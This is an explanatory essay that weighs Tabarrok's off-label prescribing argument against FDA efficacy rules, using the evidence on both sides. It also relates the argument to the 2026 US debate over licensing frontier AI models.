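# Tabarrok's off-label prescribing argument against FDA efficacy rules, and its use against AI licensing

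## How drug approval works, and what licensing AI models would mean

Off-label prescribing is the use of an approved drug for a purpose, dose or group of patients that the regulator has not approved. It is legal and common in the United States. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a review for Congress, cites estimates that it accounts for 12% to 38% of the prescriptions doctors write in their offices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires proof that a new drug works before it can be sold in the United States, but it requires no such proof when doctors prescribe an approved drug for an off-label use. In *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that if patients do well without that proof for off-label uses, the FDA should not require it for new drugs.

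The FDA has since become a common comparison in the debate over AI. Some people want governments to license the most capable models before release, much as the FDA must approve new drugs, and others cite the FDA as a warning against licensing. How far Tabarrok's argument applies to AI depends on details of drug law that the slogan "an FDA for AI" leaves out.

### The path to approval

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without submitting anything to the government. Officials who wanted it off the market had to prove that its labeling was false (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). After 107 people died from a poisonous ingredient in a product called Elixir Sulfanilamide, Congress shifted the burden of proof in 1938 by requiring makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But an application was approved automatically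 if the FDA did not act on it within a set time.

Congress added the efficacy requirement in 1962, though the public alarm that led to it was about safety. Thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, had been associated with the birth of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. The United States had largely escaped the disaster under the existing law, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the US market. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent the preceding years holding hearings on drug costs and on the poor science behind makers' claims, and thalidomide gave Congress the occasion to act on both. Since 1962 a maker has had to provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug works for its intended use. It must also wait for the FDA's express approval, whereas before 1962 the FDA's silence counted as approval.

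A developer starts with laboratory and animal studies, then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. The agency has 30 days to review the request and can put the trials on hold. The trials have three phases, and the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for each.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
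| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and refine the design of phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific population | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 make it past phase 3. Drugs have to meet the efficacy requirement in phase 3, since the phase 2 trials are too small to show whether a drug helps. But phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, because rare or slow side effects tend to appear only in larger and longer studies. Safety and efficacy are separate legal requirements, but both depend on the same trials, which complicates any plan to abolish one and keep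 the other.

The FDA considers a drug "safe" if its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, as the agency explains in *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. A safe drug can therefore have side effects, and one that is tolerable in a cancer drug could keep a remedy for athlete's foot from being approved.

### New uses for old drugs

The FDA approves a drug's label along with the drug. The label is the official statement of the drug's uses, doses and risks. To add a use, the maker files a supplemental application. Tabarrok notes that this typically requires no new safety trials, but it does require efficacy trials, and it can take longer than the original approval. The FDA cleared the first application for the antiviral drug acyclovir in 9.6 months and then took nearly seven years to approve it for shingles.

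Often nobody applies to add a new use to a drug's label. The law firm Reed Smith gives the example of methotrexate, an old generic drug. For more than two decades, specialists have considered it the safest drug to try first against juvenile dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease that can cripple children. The label still omits this use. The disease affects about 3 children in a million, and generic manufacturers lack the means to run the trials that a label change requires.

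Doctors can prescribe methotrexate to these children anyway. The FDA regulates drugs and the companies that make them, while the states regulate doctors, so once a drug is on the market, a licensed physician may generally prescribe it for whatever seems medically appropriate. The exceptions Bodie mentions are drugs whose risks lead the FDA to restrict how doctors prescribe them or pharmacies dispense them. In 1972 the agency proposed regulating off-label prescribing extensively, but it shelved the rules after the medical profession objected vehemently.

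The maker does not have this freedom, because the government can treat a company's promotion of a drug for an off-label use as evidence that the company intends the drug for that use. Prosecutors then argue that the drug is "misbranded", a theory that Steptoe's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* describes. In 2018, for example, AstraZeneca settled with the state of Texas, which had accused it of promoting the antipsychotic Seroquel for children when the label covered adults. The usual defense of these limits is that a seller is a biased source of evidence about its own product.

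Companies have challenged the limits on off-label promotion as restrictions on free speech for three decades, with mixed results. Citeline's *Off-Label Enforcement, Not Promotion, May See First Changes After Free Speech Ruling* reported that in December 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not prosecute a manufacturer under the misbranding provisions solely for speech promoting an off-label use. The trial judge in a later case, *United States v. Facteau*, wrote that the whole scheme "needs to be rethought", but a different appeals court affirmed the decision in 2023 and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. The FDA relaxed its position somewhat in January 2025. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, a company may now send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses, and the FDA will not treat that alone as evidence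 of a new intended use if the company follows its recommendations.

### Two ways to get a decision wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless product (wrongful approval) or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped (wrongful delay). More testing makes wrongful approval rarer, but patients who would have benefited wait longer. Most of the dispute over the FDA is about how to trade off these two errors.

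Tabarrok calls the cost of wrongful approval a "type II cost" and the cost of wrongful delay a "type I cost", which reverses the usual statistical labels. Statisticians start from the hypothesis that a drug does nothing, so a type I error is finding an effect that isn't there.

That common usage appears in Prasad and Makary (2026), *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, where the two officials calculate how much a second trial lowers the chance that an ineffective drug passes. At the usual threshold, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of looking beneficial in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. These figures apply only to drugs with no effect, so the number of ineffective drugs that would reach the market also depends on how many of the candidates are ineffective to begin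 with.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

For decades the FDA asked for two such trials by default. In February 2026, Prasad, then head of the agency's center for biological products, and Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced that the default would be one. They argued that drug makers now understand far better how their products work, so biological evidence can provide much of the assurance that a second trial would. They said the agency could still ask for two when, for instance, a drug's mechanism is unclear.

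Since 1997 the FDA has had legal authority to approve a drug on one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data from a related disease or from similar drugs. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. On June 22, 2026 the agency put the new default into a revised draft guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft does not change the statutory standard. It also notes that, under the draft, a statistically weaker result may suffice where there is strong prior reason to expect the drug to work, but even the usual threshold may be too lenient where there is little. Comments closed on September 22, and by December 3 a trade column, Clinical Supply Leader's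 *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, treated one trial as the FDA's standard. The efficacy requirement that Tabarrok attacked is still law, but the default number of trials is lower.

The FDA has so far mostly asked questions about new uses of old drugs. *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026), published on May 12, invited the public to name approved drugs with promising new uses that no company seems interested in adding to the label. It also asked what stops doctors and patients from using drugs off-label when a prescriber thinks it appropriate. The request changed no rules, but it described tools the FDA already has. Under a 2021 law, the agency can require label updates for certain generic drugs, including for a "relevant accepted use in clinical practice". The agency had also recently approved leucovorin for a rare genetic disorder based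 on published literature, including case reports, and data on the drug's mechanism.

In 1996, an FDA official suggested that companies could win approval for some off-label uses just by compiling the existing studies. Tabarrok replied in 2000 that such a policy would in effect return the decision to the medical profession. One approval for a rare disease is far from a general policy, but it is a step of the kind he described.

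### What it would mean to license an AI model

Pre-market licensing would make it illegal to release an AI model until a public authority has approved it. Proposals usually cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

People often confuse licensing with milder measures. Under voluntary testing, a developer lets a government body examine a model before release but can release it whatever the result. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report certain facts, such as test results, but not to wait for permission. Rules on particular uses govern what people do with a model, for example in hiring or medicine, but not its release. Only the 1938 and 1962 drug laws created a license, but drug law also has rough counterparts to most of the milder measures. The 1906 ban on false labeling worked somewhat like a disclosure rule, and the states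 govern use by regulating doctors.

Those two laws also show that a license can take different forms. The authority might require proof of safety alone or of usefulness too. If the authority misses its deadline, the product might go on sale by default, as under the 1938 law, or stay off the market, as drugs have since 1962.

### The US dispute in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and it limited access to a few partner companies. The White House began to consider a review process for new models. On May 6 (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026), Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He was talking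 about safety, the subject of the 1938 law, and not about the efficacy requirement that Tabarrok argues against.

Voluntary testing of AI models already existed. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department, had conducted 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That week the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had earlier signed similar ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

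President Trump pulled a draft executive order on AI hours before its signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed a revised version on June 2. It set up voluntary government review of models before release and cut the review window from 90 days in the draft to 30, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). It instructed the National Security Agency, working with other agencies, to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model qualifies for review. Under a new clause, nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

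Later events cast doubt on that clause. When Anthropic moved to widen access to Mythos and its sister model Fable, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable came back weeks later with new guardrails, after private talks between the company and the White House, and OpenAI delayed its 5.6 model after a reported government request. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, called the result a licensing system in disguise and in some ways worse than an open one, since nobody had published a standard for the companies to meet. That label is debatable because no general rule required approval in advance, but the practical effect on Anthropic was much the same, since its models stayed off the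 market until the government relented.

The administration kept rejecting the comparison. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* on July 3 that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). By the end of that month the government was reportedly close to a final version of its voluntary framework, but Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was truly voluntary. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI models.

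As of December 2026, developers in the United States do not appear to need a license to release a frontier model, and federal review before release remains formally voluntary. After the events of the summer, it is less clear how voluntary that review is for a company that wants to release a model over the White House's objections.

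## Tabarrok's case against the efficacy requirement

Tabarrok's paper is long, but its argument is short:

1. New drugs must pass efficacy trials.
2. New uses of old drugs need not.
3. The second system has "large benefits and few costs".
4. New drugs and new uses of old drugs are alike in the ways that matter.
5. So the second system should cover new drugs too, and Congress should abolish the efficacy requirement.

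He does not state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Earlier critics of the FDA compared the United States before and after 1962, or the United States with Europe, but in both cases much else differed besides the rules. Tabarrok used off-label prescribing to compare two sets of rules that operate at the same time, in the same hospitals and often on the same drug. Labeled uses have to meet the 1962 standard, while off-label uses only have to meet roughly the earlier one.

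*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* later restates this as a dilemma. People who think patients need proof of efficacy should want to ban off-label prescribing, and people who would allow it should want to drop the efficacy requirement. Hardly anyone wants the ban. The dilemma works well against someone who thinks no patient should take a drug without FDA-grade proof for that use, but less well against someone who rejects premise 4 and thinks a drug needs a first approval but not another for each new use.

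In his closing sentence, Tabarrok seems to go further and call for an end to the FDA's authority over new drugs in general. Off-label prescribing can't support that, because every drug that doctors prescribe off-label has already met the safety requirement.

### How common off-label prescribing is, and why

A 1991 study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 56% of cancer patients had received a drug off-label and that 33% of cancer prescriptions were off-label. Brosgart and colleagues surveyed AIDS patients in 1996 and found that 81% took at least one drug off-label and that off-label use made up 40% of all reported drug use. Tabarrok puts off-label use among children at 80% to 90% of patients, though that range comes from expert estimates, two of them in statements to Congress, and not from a survey.

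The shares of patients are much higher than the shares of prescriptions, since someone on six drugs counts even if only one of them is off-label. Tabarrok says that off-label prescribing is most widespread in these three fields, so the figures are not typical of medicine as a whole. They show that a ban would upend the treatment of some very sick people, but they don't measure how well those people did.

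Tabarrok gives three reasons why doctors prescribe off-label. One is that medical knowledge advances faster than labels change. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers on diet and stress until 1982, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium in ulcer patients' stomachs. This gave doctors a reason to try old antibiotics on ulcers. Doctors also used Taxol, which was labeled for ovarian cancer, against breast cancer years before the FDA approved that use.

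Another reason is that standard treatments often fail, and a dying patient has little to lose by trying something else. The General Accounting Office found that off-label use was more common where no standard treatment existed or where the standard treatment had already failed. Tabarrok accepts that many of these experiments do nothing and that some do harm, but he argues that a gamble can be rational even if it fails.

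The last reason is that a label change often costs more than it would earn, as with methotrexate. The FDA's review alone took more than two years on average, so a company whose patent was about to expire had little time to recover the cost.

### The evidence from off-label use itself

Only part of Tabarrok's evidence is about off-label prescribing. The most systematic piece is a 1996 study by the economist J. Howard Beales, who compared the dates on which new uses entered a standard drug compendium (a reference work in which experts list each drug's accepted uses) with the dates on which the FDA approved them. The compendium listed them two and a half years earlier on average. This is good evidence that experts can recognize a useful treatment before the FDA does. But Beales could measure that gap only for uses the FDA eventually approved, so the average doesn't show how many of the compendium's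 other entries were mistakes.

Tabarrok's most striking example is the beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. In the mid-1970s, large studies suggested that two related drugs, practolol and alprenolol, cut deaths in the first year or two after a heart attack by 40%. American doctors couldn't prescribe either drug because the FDA hadn't approved them for any use. They could prescribe propranolol off-label, though it had been studied less for this purpose, and Tabarrok writes that this saved many thousands of lives. In 1981 the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and in 1986 it approved propranolol for the same use.

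The propranolol story is a single case, and Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) complicates it. No company ever submitted practolol to the FDA, and the drug led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain. Its side effects were discovered only after 250,000 patient-years of use. Gieringer also estimated that the seven years between the first evidence in 1974 and the approval of timolol led to 45,000 to 70,000 American deaths. He assumed that doctors were usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, which is hard to reconcile with Tabarrok's version. The more patients got propranolol off-label, the fewer died from the delay, so a critic of the FDA can't claim both widespread off-label use and the full death toll.

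The paper gives less evidence about the costs of off-label prescribing. Tabarrok argues that it played little part in two disasters often blamed on it, one involving the diet-drug combination fen-phen and the other a group of heart-rhythm drugs. He gives no figure for how often off-label uses turn out not to work, which is the evidence most needed to support the "few costs" half of premise 3.

### The evidence on lost drugs and delay

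The rest of his evidence concerns the drawbacks of FDA regulation in general, and it would be just as strong if off-label prescribing did not exist.

In the best-known study, from 1973, Sam Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the number of new drugs introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, relying mainly on the size of the drug market two years earlier. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was 16. This drop is a loss only if the missing drugs would have worked, so Peltzman also looked at drugs that the American Medical Association had rated ineffective. Mulligan (2021) recounts in *Peltzman Revisited* that such drugs were more common before 1963, but their share of drug sales was slightly higher afterwards. Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

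Later work supports the direction of this result better than its size. A 1981 study by Steven Wiggins, using data from the 1970s, found that regulation had cut new drug introductions by 60%. However, the FDA's table shows an average of 19 new drugs a year for 1951–62 and 13 a year for 1963–72, a fall of about a third. The counts depend heavily on what is classed as new. The agency's figures drop from 32 in 1950 to 10 in 1951, when the table switches from an outside source to FDA records.

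The cause of the slowdown is also in doubt. Gieringer, himself a critic of the FDA, points out that it began months before the law took effect, that other countries had one too, and that thalidomide may have made companies more cautious even without the law. Peltzman's partial answer was that American introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones. Gieringer also objects to judging a drug's value by its sales, since worthless patent medicines used to sell very well. Despite its title, Mulligan's paper applies Peltzman's approach to generic drugs and Covid vaccines rather than re-estimating the effect of the 1962 law. It finds large benefits from faster approval in both cases.

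FDA officials remember the period before 1962 differently, and one told Meadows that many drugs then on sale were ineffective for their labeled uses. After 1962 the agency had to re-examine more than 3,400 drugs it had approved for safety alone, and FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision as recent as May 2026. Both accounts could be right if many drugs were useless but those drugs sold poorly.

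Gieringer's own estimate is the source of the most quoted numbers in the debate: FDA regulation prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, while delay cost 21,000 to 120,000 lives. To get the second range, he asked medical experts how much of the fall in death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. Their answers implied 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period. In a population of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 lives a year, a gain that grew by 3,700 to 7,600 with each year that passed. If every drug had come a year later, each year's total would have been lower by that amount, for a loss of 37,000 to 76,000 lives per decade. Gieringer then scaled this to the 8 to 19 months that the FDA was taking to approve important drugs. (The low end also leaves out tuberculosis, because the main drugs for it date from before 1950.)

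For the first range, he listed drug accidents around the world from 1950 to 1980 and estimated that if the United States had suffered them at the rate of other developed countries, it would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more disabling injuries over the thirty years. He treated this as one thalidomide-sized disaster every two or three decades. He doubted that the FDA deserved much credit even for thalidomide, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger. Drug researchers quoted in Regulation (2024) go further, arguing that thalidomide would have passed even under the 1962 rules.

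"Casualties" here includes injuries, so a comparison of deaths alone would look even worse for the FDA. But the two ranges have different baselines. The benefits are relative to foreign regulators, while the harms from delay are based on the FDA's entire review time, as if other countries had no review. This matters little for the 1970s, when most of the foreign countries studied were 6 to 18 months faster. Putting that gap into Gieringer's method gives roughly 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost. A more important limit for Tabarrok's argument is that the delay estimate covers the time the FDA spends reviewing applications but leaves out the years companies spend on efficacy trials. One could accept the whole estimate and still want to keep the efficacy requirement and hire more reviewers to speed up review.

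If slower approval had made American drugs safer, the United States would probably have withdrawn a smaller share of them than other countries did. Tabarrok checked this using data from Bakke and colleagues on withdrawals from 1974 to 1993. About 3% of approved drugs came off the market for safety reasons in the United States, 3% in Spain and 4% in Britain, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that delay made drugs much safer, though withdrawals are rare and also depend on how readily each regulator acts. Withdrawal rates also don't measure whether the drugs worked.

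### The drug lag has reversed

The drug lag, the delay between a drug reaching European patients and reaching American ones, was real when these studies were written. Regulation's *Rx* (1979) reported that between 1962 and early 1979, three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. By about 2000, *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* was reporting that the lag might be disappearing.

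Today the United States usually approves new drugs first. RAPS reports a median review time of 9.6 months at the FDA and 14.1 months at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), with European approval coming a median of 5.2 months after American approval. In *Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances*, Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues (2025) looked at approvals from 2018 to late 2023. Among drugs approved by both agencies, the FDA was more than six months ahead for 57% and the EMA for 11%. The size of the lead depends on the method. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which used only the year of each approval, found an average gap of about a month for 2013 to 2023. The consultancy CRA found that 37% of the 526 medicines the FDA approved from 2016 to 2025 had no EMA approval, mostly because companies had not applied.

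The FDA overtook Europe in approval speed with the efficacy requirement still in force, so the requirement can't have been the whole cause of the earlier lag. A 1992 law that let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers probably explains more. Tabarrok could fairly reply that Europe is the wrong benchmark, since drugs may arrive too late everywhere compared with a system that lets doctors decide. But the comparison with Europe no longer supports his case, as it once did.

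### Why he expects the FDA to be too cautious

Tabarrok attributes the delay to officials being blamed for approving harmful drugs but not for holding up useful ones. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, the story makes the front page, and the commissioner may lose his job. If it delays a drug that would have saved the same number, nobody can say who would have lived, and nobody complains. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told the Senate that he could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) calls the patients who die because of delays an "invisible graveyard". Tabarrok expects doctors and patients to balance the two errors better because they feel the effects of both more directly.

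This is a good account of the incentives in 1974. Since then, AIDS activists have shown that patients waiting for a drug can make themselves visible, and Congress and the FDA have created several faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of approved products had used an expedited route or a special designation, such as the one for rare diseases. Tabarrok read the early concessions to activists as proof of his point, since the agency moved only when someone made delay as damaging to it as a bad approval. That's plausible for AIDS, but the FDA is harder to describe as always too cautious if more than half of its approvals involve special treatment.

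Another problem for Tabarrok's argument is that fear of blame can't explain why review times differ between FDA divisions, since they all answer to the same Congress and newspapers. *The Cassidy Report on the FDA*, a February 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, cites a later study by Tabarrok and two colleagues, which found that these differences are marked and have no clear cause. The post suggests that spreading the faster divisions' practices would bring large gains, whatever one thinks about abolishing the agency's powers.

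### What would replace the veto

Tabarrok would keep the FDA but let companies sell drugs without its approval. The agency could certify drugs that meet its standards, perhaps in competition with private certifiers. Companies would seek certification because it helps sales, just as makers of electrical appliances seek the Underwriters Laboratories mark. The FDA could also support trials, especially of off-patent drugs, and collect reports of side effects. *From off-label prescribing towards a new FDA*, a follow-up paper, calls this a "Consumer Reports model", after the American magazine that tests and rates products.

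Two other checks already apply to off-label prescribing. Courts can penalize doctors who depart from accepted professional standards, and patients can sue manufacturers. Insurers also use expert compendia to help decide what to cover. By 2000, 23 states required insurers to cover some off-label prescriptions, and in New Mexico a managed-care plan could not refuse coverage because a use was off-label if at least one standard compendium recognized that use as safe and effective. So in part of the market, insurance coverage already depended partly on efficacy judgments by experts outside the FDA.

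Gieringer wanted something similar, with "NOT FDA APPROVED" printed on the package and signed consent for the riskiest drugs. He acknowledged that warnings might not be enough for antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took the drug. The case for letting patients choose is weaker for antibiotics than for drugs whose risks fall only on the patient.

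### When testing first pays

Requiring a trial first is worthwhile when the harm it prevents from uses that fail is greater than the cost of the trial plus the benefit lost by delaying uses that work.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A use that works gives patients 100 extra years of healthy life for every year it is available. A use that fails costs them 60 a year, through side effects and missed treatment, and doctors take five years to give it up. A trial takes three years, always gives the right answer, and costs the equivalent of 30 healthy years. Testing a use that works therefore loses 3 × 100 = 300 healthy years, and testing a use that fails saves 5 × 60 = 300. If *p* is the share of uses that work, testing first pays when

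300 × (1 − *p*) > 300 × *p* + 30

which is true when *p* is below 45%.

| Share of uses that work | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Trial cost | Net gain from testing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 60 | 30 | +150 |
| 40% | 180 | 120 | 30 | +30 |
| 60% | 120 | 180 | 30 | −90 |
| 80% | 60 | 240 | 30 | −210 |

The threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If doctors notice a failure within one year instead of five, testing is worthwhile only when fewer than about 8% of uses work. If they take fifteen years, it is worthwhile when fewer than about 72% work. If no company will fund the trial, as with many old generic drugs, the requirement amounts to a ban. If patients then lose twenty years of benefit instead of three, the ban is worthwhile only when fewer than about 13% of uses work.

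By the FDA's typical figures, about 25% to 30% of the drugs that enter phase 3 pass it. Some of the others are dropped for reasons other than not working, but under the first set of numbers, a pass rate that low favors testing. Off-label uses that experts have already listed in a compendium probably work more often, though Tabarrok doesn't measure how much more. His case for extending the off-label system to new drugs requires either that far more of them work than those figures suggest, or that doctors find out quickly when a drug doesn't work.

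## The case for keeping the efficacy requirement

Defenders of the efficacy requirement doubt that doctors quickly learn which drugs don't work. They also doubt that off-label prescribing is a good guide to new drugs, because every drug prescribed off-label already has FDA approval for another use. Few published replies seem to address Tabarrok's paper by name, so much of the defense has to rely on general research about off-label prescribing.

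### How much off-label prescribing has evidence behind it

Doctors bled their patients for centuries, so common use is weak evidence that a treatment works. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, a 2006 study by David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford, tried to measure how much off-label prescribing had good evidence behind it. The study used national data from 2001 on which drugs office doctors prescribed for which diagnoses. It covered the 100 most used drugs and 60 other common ones picked at random, according to Dartmouth Medical School (2006). For each pairing of drug and diagnosis, the researchers recorded whether the FDA had approved the use and, if not, whether it had strong scientific support.

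About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support. So roughly 15% of all use of these drugs was unapproved and poorly supported. Psychiatric drugs had the weakest support, with strong evidence for only 4% of their off-label use.

A use that lacks good evidence may still work, however, and Dartmouth Medicine notes that the study did not assess patient safety. In *Should We Prevent Off-Label Drug Prescriptions?*, Tunçel (2022) gives the example of aspirin. The first signs that it prevents second heart attacks emerged in the 1960s and 1970s, long after its patent had expired, so no company had a reason to pay for trials. Doctors prescribed it off-label until government-funded studies led to approval in 1985.

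Off-label use of a hemophilia drug is a counterexample. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, describes a study that found hospitals used the drug for its approved purpose only 3% of the time. Off-label uses included severe bleeding after injuries and bleeding inside the skull. The researchers found no evidence that the drug helped in its off-label uses, and in some of them patients had more blood clots.

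*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of harm, followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions from primary care clinics between 2005 and 2009. The clinics' electronic records had a field for the reason for each prescription, so the researchers could tell which were off-label. Almost 12% were, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence, according to The Rheumatologist.

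Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment on off-label drugs and 12.5 on labeled ones, or about one extra event for every 116 years of treatment. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that the risk was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong evidence than for labeled uses. For off-label uses with strong evidence, it was 10% higher, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% lower to 38% higher). The researchers describe this as the same risk as for labeled use, but that group had only about 3,400 prescriptions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

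Observational data like these can't show that prescribing off-label caused the extra events. Doctors often go off-label because a patient is unusually sick or the standard drug has failed. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* quotes a researcher who expected the result because such patients are already more vulnerable, which may be why drug companies left them out of their trials. The study also counted only harms, so it can't show whether the patients were better or worse off on balance.

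Both sides can cite the results split by strength of evidence. Off-label uses with strong evidence showed no clear extra risk, as Tabarrok would expect if good evidence matters more than FDA approval. But four-fifths of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that off-label uses "typically have extensive scientific support". Joshua Sharfstein of Johns Hopkins, quoted in The Rheumatologist, said the major issue was that the FDA had not weighed the risks and benefits of these uses, and the Quebec figures suggest that often nobody else had either.

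Tabarrok wrote before either study, but he anticipated the complaint. He distinguishes off-label prescribing from improper prescribing, which falls short of the profession's accepted practice, for instance because a doctor hasn't heard of a safer drug. He argues that the remedy is to inform doctors better, which outlawing off-label use would not do. That's reasonable, but he applies the distinction inconsistently. To show how common off-label prescribing is, he cites surveys that count every unapproved use, good or bad, but he leaves improper prescribing out of his review of its drawbacks. If Congress dropped the efficacy requirement, doctors would prescribe some new drugs improperly too, and the comparison should include that harm.

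Doctors may not know when they are prescribing off-label. American Medical News (2009) reported a national survey in which doctors were right about half the time when asked whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use. Tabarrok could reply that a doctor needs to know whether a drug works, not what its label covers. But doctors who wrongly believe that the FDA has checked a use have less reason to look up the evidence themselves.

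The best evidence for Tabarrok's argument is Tunçel's study, which used nine years of records from 386 French general practitioners. About 21% of the drugs they prescribed for depression were off-label. Sicker patients may get different drugs, so Tunçel separated the drug's effect from the effect of the patient's condition by using data on drug companies' spending on marketing to doctors. This spending influences what a doctor prescribes but should not otherwise affect whether the patient recovers. Patients on off-label drugs were no less likely to recover. In Tunçel's model, banning off-label use would have raised spending on prescriptions by 15%, or by 26% after new price negotiations, without improving patients' health.

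This is a good argument against a ban on off-label prescribing, at least for depression, but a weaker one for dropping the efficacy requirement, because regulators had already approved all of these drugs for some use. A middle position is to restrict only the off-label uses that lack high-quality evidence, as Rosoff and Coleman (2011) propose in *The Case for Legal Regulation of Physicians’ Off-Label Prescribing*.

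### What a new use owes to the first approval

Tabarrok is right that the law treats off-label uses as it treated new drugs before 1962, but his comparison understates what doctors know about the drugs they prescribe off-label. Such a drug has usually been through phase 3 trials for another use, and often through years of ordinary use as well. Doctors therefore know what doses people tolerate, which side effects to watch for, and that the drug does something useful in at least one disease. The biggest gap in Tabarrok's argument is that off-label prescribing shows how medicine copes without an efficacy trial for one use when there has been a trial for another, but not how it would cope without either.

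Robertson, in *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2017), argues that approval rules also produce knowledge that the unregulated market did not. Once a company publishes a trial, anyone can use the result without paying for it, so companies left to themselves will run too few trials. The law makes the company that stands to profit from the drug pay for the trial.

Robertson also argues for treating new uses differently from new drugs, because patients can already get an approved drug off-label. Requiring trials before a company may promote a new use doesn't stop patients from getting the drug, but it gives the company a reason to run the trials. In 2014 the FDA approved 40 new uses of existing drugs and 44 new drugs.

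Tabarrok doubts that the limits on promotion lead to many extra trials. Most drugs are off patent or close to it, many new uses have small markets, and some companies would run the trials anyway because better information makes a drug more valuable. The count of 40 can't settle this, since it doesn't show what companies would have done without the limits. But his first two reasons have less force for a new drug with years of patent left and a large market. A requirement is most likely to lead a company to run a useful trial on a drug of that kind.

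Tabarrok has a better reply in a footnote about levamisole. Its makers applied in the early 1970s to sell it as a treatment for worms, and the FDA did not approve it. In 1990 the agency approved it for colon cancer. If it had been on the market earlier, doctors could have tried it off-label against cancer, and Tabarrok thinks thousands of people may have died because of the delay. The number is speculative, but he is right that when the FDA rejects a drug for its first use, patients also lose any later uses doctors might have found.

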